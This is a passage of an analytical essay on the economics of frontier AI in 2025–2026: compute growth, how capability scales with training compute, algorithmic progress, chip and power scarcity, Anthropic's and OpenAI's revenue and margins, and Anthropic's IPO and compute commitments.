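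Chips have improved faster at running models than at raw calculation. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, rose 4.6 times, while peak performance in 8-bit operations rose 2.6 times. Much of the difference comes from Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which have more and faster memory. Agents need that memory to store a long record of their work. The Russian report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes the 4.6-fold rise as a calculated potential. In Epoch's test with the model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 handled only about half the expected load. Epoch also expects growth to slow, because the next generation of chips will be about 2.2 times better than the GB300, which was itself eight times better than the older H200.

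Spending has not had to grow as fast as compute, because chips have become cheaper relative to their performance. Heffernan cites Epoch's finding that performance per dollar has risen by about 49 percent a year since 2023. If that also holds for training runs, compute that grows 5 times a year needs a budget that grows about 3.4 times a year. If models come out 18 months after the money for them is committed, the money committed now would be about six times what was committed for the models coming out now. Comparing this year's capex with this year's models therefore makes the spending look much less productive than it may turn out to be.

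### What ten times the compute buys

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the link from compute to capability with a regression. They fit a straight line through data on many models, with each model's ECI score plotted against the natural logarithm of its training compute. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1 to 10 units of compute counts as much as going from 10 to 100. The slope of the line is about 6.5 ECI points for each unit of the natural logarithm.

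A tenfold increase in training compute is associated with a gain of about 15 points, which is the slope of 6.5 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10 (about 2.3). Doubling compute is associated with a gain of about 4.5 points. On the capability scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, this slope is also the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute.

The relationship has stayed close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude. Each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, the score rises by about the same number of points, so the returns to each added unit of compute diminish steeply. If the first 15 points take a laboratory from $100 million of training compute to $1 billion, the next 15 take it to $10 billion at the same prices. A laboratory with a flat training budget would still gain about 2.6 points a year from cheaper chips.

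The slope also gives a rough test of whether the known inputs explain the pace of progress. The calculation here is original but uses published figures. Compute that grows fivefold a year contributes 6.5 × ln 5, or 10.5 points a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a widely used estimate for pretraining, and this has exactly the same effect as a threefold increase in compute, they contribute another 6.5 × ln 3, or 7.1 points. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) The total is 17.6 points a year, but by Epoch's measurements the best score has risen by only 14 to 15 points a year since 2024.

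Changing any one of the three numbers would close the gap.

| Change | From compute | From algorithms | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 7.1 | 17.6 |
| Compute grows 3.1 times a year, not 5 | 7.4 | 7.1 | 14.5 |
| Algorithms improve 1.9 times a year, not 3 | 10.5 | 4.2 | 14.7 |
| Slope is 5.4 points, not 6.5 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 14.6 |

Slower growth in training compute is quite plausible. The rate of 5 times a year describes a trend that began in 2020, but the index's pace is measured from 2024. Since 2024, the supply of chips has grown more slowly, and at least one prominent model used less training compute than its predecessor.

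The slope may also be too steep. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a regression on compute alone attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute. Adding a separate term for algorithms then counts those gains twice. If the two had always grown in proportion, the 10.5 points attributed to compute would already include everything algorithms contributed. The measured 14 to 15 points lie between 10.5 and the full 17.6.

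Slower algorithmic progress is harder to reconcile with most estimates. Cunningham and colleagues list two other estimates, 3.5 and 10 times a year, that cover the whole process of making a model, not just pretraining. At 10 times a year, algorithms alone would add 15 points and the total would exceed 25. Spending on training data and on letting models reason longer before they answer also raises scores, so counting it separately would widen the gap further.

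A comparison between countries gives a similar slope. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated that 16 times as much training compute would put the United States about 13 months ahead of China if Chinese laboratories didn't learn from the outputs of American models (Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*). At a slope of 6.5, a 16-fold increase in compute is worth 18 points, or 14 to 15 months at the recent pace. A slope of about 5.7 would give 13 months. This check is limited because the institute also used the ECI.

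An error of this size is tolerable for the feedback loops. A slope of 5.4 rather than 6.5 would make every loop through training compute about a sixth weaker. The larger doubt is whether compute and algorithms can be treated as separate contributions at all.

### Algorithms that need scale

Epoch and others estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions produced that gain.

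They began with a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. For each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. Most of the modern components saved less than half the compute. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying all the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the design that came before the transformer, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for inventions they didn't test, the total gain for small models stayed under a hundredfold.

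The missing gains appeared in larger models. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a low level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher level, which takes more compute to reach. The modern components, by contrast, gave about the same efficiency gain at every model size tested.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute budgets of 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, named after a DeepMind model, corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training text, which matters more as models grow. It multiplies the gain by another 3.7. All the other inventions together multiply it by about 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the total when measured logarithmically. For a small run of 10¹⁶ FLOP,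 algorithmic progress may have been only about 20-fold over the whole period, less than the improvement in hardware.

The result means that a measured yearly rate of algorithmic progress can depend on the baseline and on growth in compute. Suppose a laboratory uses the same modern transformer algorithm every year but trains with more compute each time. Measured against an LSTM, its efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale. Measured against an ordinary transformer, it doesn't rise at all. Some apparent algorithmic progress may therefore come from spending on compute rather than from new algorithms.

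The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), while frontier models have many billions, so the results for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation. Few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs well, and better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data and stopped at inventions from 2023, which leaves out most of the recent progress in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error. A gain of about 6.5-fold in the original estimate remains unexplained.

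Even so, their reconstruction fits the index fairly well. It implies that algorithms improved by a factor of about 2.1 a year. Using that factor instead of 3 lowers the sum of the contributions from 17.6 to about 15.3 points a year, close to the measured pace.

Slower growth in compute could slow progress directly and also by reducing algorithmic gains. Suppose compute growth falls from 5 times a year to 2.5 times. With a slope of 6.5, the contribution of compute drops from 10.5 to 6 points a year. If algorithmic gains don't depend on scale, they still add 7.1 points, and total progress falls from 17.6 to 13.1. If they do depend on scale, they add less than that. At the rate of about 1.5 times a year that Cunningham and colleagues quote for small models, they would add only 2.6 points, and the total would fall to 8.6. That case is pessimistic because compute would still be growing.

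New ideas would also become harder to find. An invention that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small experiment, so a laboratory short of compute might discard it. This is one reason to think that algorithmic progress depends on the large share of compute used for experiments.

The finding therefore strengthens the feedback loops that depend on spending and weakens the one in which AI systems improve algorithms without extra hardware. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, doubling compute quadruples capability while algorithms are plentiful. If compute stops growing, capability eventually stops growing too, however many AI researchers are working.

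They also give a reason to doubt that the future would look like this. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected ever more compute. With a fixed supply, laboratories would have reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as some university groups already do. Past data can't settle the matter, since no frontier laboratory has yet had to work for years without more compute.

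### When extra money buys higher prices

The calculations so far assume a steady price for compute. When chips are scarce, some of the extra spending only raises their price. Suppose the industry spends 50 percent more on chips and the price rises by 20 percent. The industry then gets 25 percent more chips (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25). With a slope of 6.5, it gains about 1.5 ECI points instead of the 2.6 it would have gained at the old price.

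Extra spending has a larger effect on a single laboratory's progress than on the industry's. A laboratory that outbids its rivals gets nearly all the chips it pays for, and the rivals go without. If they all raise their bids together, most of the extra money goes to the suppliers until someone builds more capacity. Estimates of how spending affects one company's progress can therefore overstate how much spending affects the field.

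Memory and the capacity to run AI models both showed signs of scarcity in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in May that memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, and that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Memory's share of the cost would have risen somewhat even at constant prices, because newer chips carry more of it. But Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told Dwarkesh Patel in March that he expected an "enormous incoming memory crunch."

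He also argued that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier, even though much faster chips had come out since. Used computer hardware normally loses value quickly. Scarcity could explain the increase, or better models could be earning more from each hour on the same chip, which lets laboratories pay more for it. Both would raise the rental price, but only scarcity would mean that buyers get less for their money than before.

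Buyers also reported that they couldn't get enough compute. Anthropic's prospectus describes "a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". According to IRIB News' *کمبود ظرفیت پردازشی؛ توسعه هوش مصنوعی کند میشود؟* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that about $220 billion of capex would not meet all of 2026's demand, and that he expected the same in 2027. Both companies benefit if investors believe demand is strong. Still, a company that spends this much and has customers waiting evidently can't buy all the capacity it needs quickly.

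Higher prices should eventually lead memory and chip makers to build new factories and increase supply, but that takes years and has its own bottlenecks. Dylan Patel expects the main constraint by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips.

Opinion on electricity is more divided. Patel thinks the United States will be able to supply enough power, while Heffernan thinks electricity may prove to be the binding constraint. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has so far kept rising, doubling every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for computing capacity has doubled faster, every seven months, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

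Connecting these sites to the grid raises the question of who pays. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reported. Anthropic had already promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its own data centres need, bring new power generation online and use less electricity at times of peak demand. Such promises may help a company get connected, but keeping them raises the cost of each gigawatt.

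Money helps less against local opposition. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, 2026) describes protests in many American communities over water, electricity prices and environmental damage. By August, data centres were becoming a major issue for the November midterm elections. Developers cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years, according to a count by The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

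At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, $85 billion would pay for about 2.7 gigawatts, roughly a quarter of the power the world's AI chips needed at the start of 2026. The real loss is probably smaller, since some developers will have built elsewhere. But moving a project still delays it, because the developer has to find new land, apply for new permits and wait for another grid connection. Opposition may also grow as developers propose sites near more communities, which would make it a balancing loop that strengthens as the boom grows.

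## How capability brings in revenue that pays for more compute

In the first half of 2025, the money Anthropic had left from customers' payments after the cost of serving them would have covered about 2 percent of its spending on research compute. A year later, it covered all of that spending, with several billion dollars to spare. Anthropic needed models that could do work people would pay for, customers willing to hand that work over, and serving costs low enough to leave it a large share of the payments. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, yet in the third quarter of 2026 its revenue covered only about half its costs.

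### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Moran reports $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. These figures come from Anthropic's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the 2026 accounts are unaudited.

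OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks and unnamed sources. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. For the third quarter of 2026, The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* relies on one person familiar with the matter. The OpenAI figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the growth rates in that report.

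| Revenue | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.38 billion | about $3.4 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | about $6.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |

Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. When a cloud platform resells Claude, Anthropic treats the platform's cut as a marketing cost, so its revenue includes money it doesn't keep. Partner fees and marketing took about 19 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Removing the same share from Anthropic's third-quarter revenue leaves $13.7 billion, still well above OpenAI's figure.

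Run rates are more recent but less reliable. Anthropic's was close to $7 billion in October 2025, when the company hoped to reach between $20 billion and $26 billion in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Aims To Nearly Triple Its Annualized Revenue To $26 Billion*. Mint reports that the run rate reached $81 billion on 31 October 2026, about three times the upper goal.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Hindustan Times ran the Journal's article as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. But in late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had put the figure near $70 billion.

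The higher number is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's quarterly revenue. If September's revenue times twelve was $70 billion, OpenAI earned $5.8 billion that month. That would leave $4.2 billion for July and August together, less per month than it earned in the spring. OpenAI's metric combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, so a short burst of heavy use could have inflated the number.

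### What a better model adds to sales

Anthropic charges most customers by usage, so its revenue rises as soon as they give a better model more work. ChatGPT subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so OpenAI earns more from subscriptions only when more people sign up or existing subscribers choose a more expensive plan. Better models should therefore raise OpenAI's revenue more slowly.

More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The new models didn't create all of that revenue, because many customers had probably moved over work they were already paying for. Changes in total sales around a release are better evidence of how much revenue a new model adds. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled over the next two months, when users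 gave GPT-6.2 a mixed reception. However, some of the surge may have come from OpenAI's steep price cut in July and its new agents.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, about the same pace as in late 2025. thezvi attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker in practice, and people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 but were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Yet Opus 4.8 had scored higher than Opus 4.7 on the ECI.

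The blogger expected Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, to revive growth. Anthropic's run rate then rose 14 percent in October, up from roughly 10 percent a month between May and September. That fits the prediction, but it is only one month of data.

### Wide adoption, concentrated spending

By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over twelve months, up from more than 950 a year earlier. But most of the company's growth came from organisations that were already customers a year earlier. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that customers who together spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900, including those who cut back or left, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that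 total revenue over twelve months grew about thirteenfold. If both measures cover the same period, the earlier customers account for roughly 70 percent of current revenue.

More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, already spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. That minimum is small for a company of that size, less than the cost of one experienced engineer. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each.

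This pattern gives some support to Goswami's argument that slow adoption limits the boom. Many large firms have bought AI, but few have reorganised much of their work around it. Executives may feel more dependent on AI than their spending would indicate. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* cites a poll of 500 US executives by the automation company Zapier, in which 47 percent said their business would stop functioning properly without its main AI vendor. Even an essential service brings the laboratory little money for compute if it is cheap.

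Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* examines whether demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and its other products is nearing saturation. That depends on why the heaviest users spend so much more than everyone else. If they are just early adopters, spending by typical firms still has a lot of growth ahead. But if they spend heavily because software is their business, a bank or a retailer may never need nearly as much.

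### What remains after serving customers

Each request uses compute, so a laboratory can lose money on every sale. Anthropic almost did in early 2025. The table is based on the company's accounts and on estimates by Tom's Hardware.

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Share left after serving costs | 12% | 85% |
| Share left after partner fees and marketing as well | 2% | 66% |
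| Amount left | about $0.02 billion | about $10.8 billion |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Late in 2025, Anthropic expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after serving costs, to be 77 percent in 2028, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor*. It passed that level in the first half of 2026, if the forecast and the 2026 figure use the same definition.

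Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute climbed from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, partly because of timing. Anthropic had ordered its compute well in advance, so its costs didn't rise with demand. Because customers wanted more than it could supply, it could fill its machines without large discounts.

That advantage was shrinking by the third quarter. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, so it earned only about $1.70 of revenue for each dollar it spent on them. The company's explanation, quoted in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), was that short-term capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts.

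An average margin of 85 percent is therefore a poor guide to how much profit the next dollar of sales will add. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, but its operating result worsened by $1.5 billion. Without $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, the result would have improved by only about $0.5 billion. Some of the expensive compute may have gone to research, in which case this comparison understates the profit on the extra sales.

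Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity. If Anthropic keeps spending nearly 60 percent of its revenue on compute, as it did in the third quarter, it will need about $175 billion in annual revenue to pay for them, more than twice its October run rate.

OpenAI is further from breaking even. It lost $10.9 billion from operations on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Revenue covered about 48 percent of its costs, up from 38 percent in 2025. While investors fund the gap, an extra dollar of revenue may reduce how much OpenAI raises in its next round instead of paying for more compute.

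### Ten times the revenue for every 15 index points

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, fitted an exponential curve relating the leading AI company's annualised revenue to AI capability, as measured by the ECI. It found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI, or about 17 percent per point. The group uses the curve to forecast when AI will automate coding, by guessing how much the leading company will be earning by then.

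On the capability scale of Cunningham and colleagues, revenue grew tenfold for every 15 points, which is an elasticity of revenue to capability of about 0.15 (the natural logarithm of 10, divided by 15). Their elasticity of capability to training compute is 6.5. The product of the two is almost exactly 1, so ten times the training compute went with about ten times the revenue.

If both relationships were causal, and laboratories spent a constant share of revenue on training compute, the loop between customer revenue and compute could sustain exponential growth without money from investors or governments. This is an original calculation from published slopes, and the loop's true gain is probably lower.

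Much of the correlation could arise simply because both quantities rose over the same period. The frontier has risen at a steady pace since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so anything else that grew about tenfold a year over that time would appear to depend on the index in the same way. During those years, laboratories also hired sales staff, cloud platforms added the laboratories' models, and customers learned to trust those models. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its curve leaves out changes in margins and in the share of compute that serves customers.

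The choice of company also matters. The next table assumes that the frontier rose 15 points between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026.

| Revenue series | Growth per 15 points | Elasticity of revenue to capability | Gain of the customers' loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 times | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| AI Futures Project's curve | 10 times | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI together | 5 to 6 times | 0.11 | 0.7 |
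| OpenAI | nearly 3 times | 0.07 | 0.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic were both selling models at or near the frontier, yet Anthropic grew about four times as much. Some of its growth was probably business that OpenAI would otherwise have won. Such switching cancels out in the two companies' combined revenue, so the combined figures are a better guide to the whole field. A feedback gain of 0.7 would multiply an outside investment by about 3.3, while a gain of 0.5 would only double it.

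Even the combined figure includes growth that would have happened without better models. But both laboratories might have earned more from their models if compute had been plentiful. The AI Futures Project expects the leader's revenue to grow more slowly from now on, by a factor of 5 to 7 a year.

### Cheaper models, free users and lost search advertising

Competition and better algorithms quickly make any fixed level of capability cheaper. Yeni Şafak cites data from the research firm Morningstar in which the price of AI text processing fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. At the lower price, revenue stays constant only if customers process 34 times as much text. Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan thinks usage is growing fast enough that even a further 90 percent price cut would not reduce total spending.

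A laboratory can have less money for research even when its revenue is stable, because more usage costs more to serve. Suppose it cuts its price by 20 percent and usage rises by 25 percent, so that it still takes in $100. If its margin was 85 percent before the cut, its serving cost rises from $15 to $18.75, leaving $81.25. If its margin was 12 percent, the cost rises from $88 to $110, and it loses $10. More efficient models can offset the added cost. Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40 percent through lower prices and better efficiency, while preserving its margins.

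Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what laboratories can charge. Epoch's research puts them about four months behind closed models, which is roughly 5 ECI points at the recent pace of progress. The Chinese company Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of all text in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Developers there seem willing to pay heavily for the last few months of progress on some tasks while sending routine work to cheaper models. A laboratory can charge this premium only while it stays ahead, so some of its research spending protects revenue it already has.

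Much of the value people get from AI never becomes revenue for the companies that develop it. Generative AI reached nearly 53 percent of the population within three years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But only about 8.5 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 100 million people, pay for it. Advertising in ChatGPT brings in $3 billion a year at the current rate, or about $2.50 per weekly user. A better free model may therefore save people a lot of time but add little to OpenAI's compute budget.

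AI can also take revenue from its owner's existing business. Google earns money when people click on advertisements beside its search results, and a direct answer from an AI system gives them less reason to click. Suppose an AI product earns Google $10 billion but costs it $6 billion in search advertising. Google then has only $4 billion more to spend on compute, while a laboratory with no search business would have the full $10 billion from the same product.

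If the same users would otherwise have left for ChatGPT, however, Google would have lost the $6 billion anyway, so its product is worth the full amount. Fear of that loss can justify spending on AI even when the product adds little to Google's total revenue.

### Whether AI investors supply the customers' money

Anthropic's sales are good evidence that businesses value its models. Most customers pay for what they use and can cut back at any time. Its customers include more than half of the Fortune 500, companies that mostly fund their spending from their own earnings. Existing customers increased their spending about ninefold in a year, which would be strange if the models were of little use to them.

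Sceptics can reply that many companies buy AI with investors' money. Suppose a start-up pays Anthropic $100 for compute-heavy coding work and resells it for $80. The start-up's customers fund $80 of Anthropic's revenue, and its investors fund the other $20. If those investors lose confidence, Anthropic loses the $20 at the same time as raising capital becomes more expensive for it. Circular financing adds to the problem, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft both invest in Anthropic and buy from it.

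The size and growth of Anthropic's revenue don't establish whether it is circular, meaning that the money originally came from AI investors. About 48 percent of sales in the first nine months of 2026 went through its cloud partners, but that is weak evidence of circularity, because a bank that buys Claude through Amazon is still spending its own money. The concentration of sales among five customers would matter more if they were start-ups that sell AI services at a loss. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much revenue comes from distillation, in which other developers pay to use Claude's outputs to train their own models. That money may come from AI investors, and distillation helps competitors catch up.

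The most useful figure would be the share of revenue from customers whose operations generate enough cash to pay their AI bills. For companies that resell AI, gross margins before any investor subsidy would show whether their users pay the full cost. Laboratories could also report separately what they earn from their shareholders' own use, from other AI developers and from everyone else.

Even without those disclosures, a fall in funding is a test of demand. Investors marked down AI shares in the autumn of 2026, yet Anthropic's run rate grew by $10 billion in October, which is some evidence that the demand is real. But a start-up that raised money in the summer may have enough cash for a year or more, so any spending cuts it has to make might not affect Anthropic's revenue until late 2027.

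## Why investors fund laboratories that lose money

Goldman Sachs analysts expect Anthropic's annual free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) to stay negative until 2030, according to Mint. Investors still gave the company more than $100 billion in November 2026. They were paying for a share of profits that may arrive in the 2030s, and Anthropic can spend their money on compute now.

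Better models attract this money by raising investors' expectations. Suppose investors think a laboratory has a 40 percent chance of earning profits worth $1 trillion in today's money and will otherwise fail. They would value it at $400 billion. If an impressive new model leads them to raise their estimate to 50 percent, they would value the laboratory at $500 billion, and it could sell the same stake for 25 percent more.

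### The same stake at five valuations

Anthropic's share sales show how large this effect can be. Euro2day's *Anthropic* (2025) covers the two 2025 rounds, and The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026) covers the May 2026 round. The last column of the table shows how much data-centre capacity a 5 percent stake would pay for at New Carlisle's cost of about $32 billion per gigawatt.

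| Share sale | Valuation | Raised | Share sold | A 5% stake raises | Capacity it buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $3.5 billion | 5.7% | $3.1 billion | 0.1 GW |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $13 billion | 7.1% | $9.2 billion | 0.3 GW |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $30 billion | 7.9% | $19 billion | 0.6 GW |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $65 billion | 6.7% | $48 billion | 1.5 GW |
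| November 2026 | about $1.5 trillion | about $105 billion | 7.0% | $75 billion | 2.3 GW |

Anthropic sold between 6 and 8 percent of itself each time, but the last sale raised 30 times as much as the first, almost entirely because the price was higher. Anthropic could instead have sold a smaller stake as the price rose and raised the same amount.

Anthropic's revenue grew even faster than its valuation. Early in 2025 investors valued the company at about 60 times its annualized revenue of roughly $1 billion. The multiple was about 21 in May 2026 and 19 at the listing. This decline suggests that the valuation wasn't pure mania, in which investors would probably have paid more and more for each dollar of revenue. It doesn't prove that the price is reasonable, because the multiple normally falls as a company grows and has less of its growth ahead.

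A rough calculation shows how much profit would justify the price. If shareholders want a return of 10 percent a year and receive no dividends, a company worth $1.5 trillion today must be worth $3.9 trillion in ten years. At a valuation of 25 times annual profit, it would then need to earn about $156 billion a year. If Anthropic kept 30 percent of its revenue as profit, it would need revenue of about $520 billion, more than six times its run rate in October 2026. Selling more shares along the way would raise these figures, because the same profit would be divided among more shares.

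### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sent US regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026 and published the prospectus on 26 October. On 10 November it offered shares at $70 to $78, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported. Demand was strong enough for the company to raise the price and the number of shares, and it sold 980 million at $83 each, for $81.3 billion.

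About $79.4 billion of this went to Anthropic, which issued 956 million new shares. The seven founders sold more than 23 million of their own, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares in a private placement, a sale to chosen investors outside the public offering. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026), the banks running the offering used their right to sell extra shares, which raised the public sale to $93.5 billion.

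The $1.5 trillion valuation includes employees' stock options and restricted shares. Observer counted only the shares outstanding after the sale, which gave $1.02 trillion at $78 a share, or about $1.1 trillion at $83. Valuations in private funding rounds usually include options too, so $1.5 trillion is the better figure to compare with May's $965 billion.

The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17. Had the new shares been sold at that closing price instead of the offer price, Anthropic would have raised $13.5 billion more. Three trading days later, the shares closed at $81.91, below the offer price. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* mentions the wider fall in technology shares, the enlarged offering and complaints that existing backers had received too many shares. The banks had also lost one way to support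 the price. In most offerings, they sell extra shares they don't own, then buy shares in the market to cover them if the price falls. Here they had already taken the extra shares from the offering.

Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day* reported that the share price had recovered to a high of $123.20 by early December, 48 percent above the offer price. A ban on selling by some employees and early investors was due to expire on 15 December, freeing up to 303 million more shares for sale.

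Anthropic keeps the money it has raised even if its share price later falls. A lower price would hurt it when it next sells shares or pays staff with them.

The net loss in Anthropic's prospectus makes the company look far less profitable than it is. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but the operating loss for that period was about $1.3 billion. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

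Most of the difference is a $94 billion charge on convertible notes and similar financing, which investors can exchange for shares. Suppose a set of notes converts into 1 percent of the company. If the company's value rises from $400 billion to $1 trillion, the notes become worth $10 billion instead of $4 billion, and Anthropic must record a $6 billion loss under accounting rules, though no cash leaves the company. Investors' growing optimism has therefore made the reported losses larger. Hindustan Times found in the prospectus that the charge was $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025.

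### What the $900 billion of commitments includes

Published figures for the compute Anthropic has agreed to buy differ by almost $400 billion.

| Figure | Origin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Confidential prospectus, reported 29 September | Six partners over about a decade |
| Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch estimate, 26 October | Commitments and possible spending, on differing terms |
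| $895.4 billion | Amended prospectus, 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases to 2045 |
| $900.9 billion | Amended prospectus, 10 November | The same, brought up to date |

MarketWatch had to estimate the total because Anthropic blacked it out in its first public version, according to IBTimes UK. The reports of more than $900 billion therefore match the final figure in the 10 November filing.

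CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* lists $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion in equipment leases linked to Broadcom and up to $84.5 billion for xAI. Adding $20 billion for AMD, an amount Anthropic expects that contract to exceed, gives $518 billion, which matches the earliest figure. Anthropic can cancel most of the xAI contract with 90 days' notice, but it must pay nearly all of the first four commitments whether or not it uses the capacity. Those four make up 80 percent of the total, the same share given in the prospectus. That share may not hold for the longer list of commitments behind the $900 billion figure.

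About half of the money falls due after 2030. Of the $895.4 billion in the 2 November version, Anthropic expects to incur $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the first twelve months. Spending over the remaining three and a quarter years to the end of 2030 would average about $116 billion a year.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). That money and the $105 billion from its listing would cover a little over half of what it expects to owe by the end of 2030. The rest has to come from customers or another round of investment. Anthropic says it is buying so far ahead because compute availability will limit its growth more than demand will.

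### OpenAI and SpaceX

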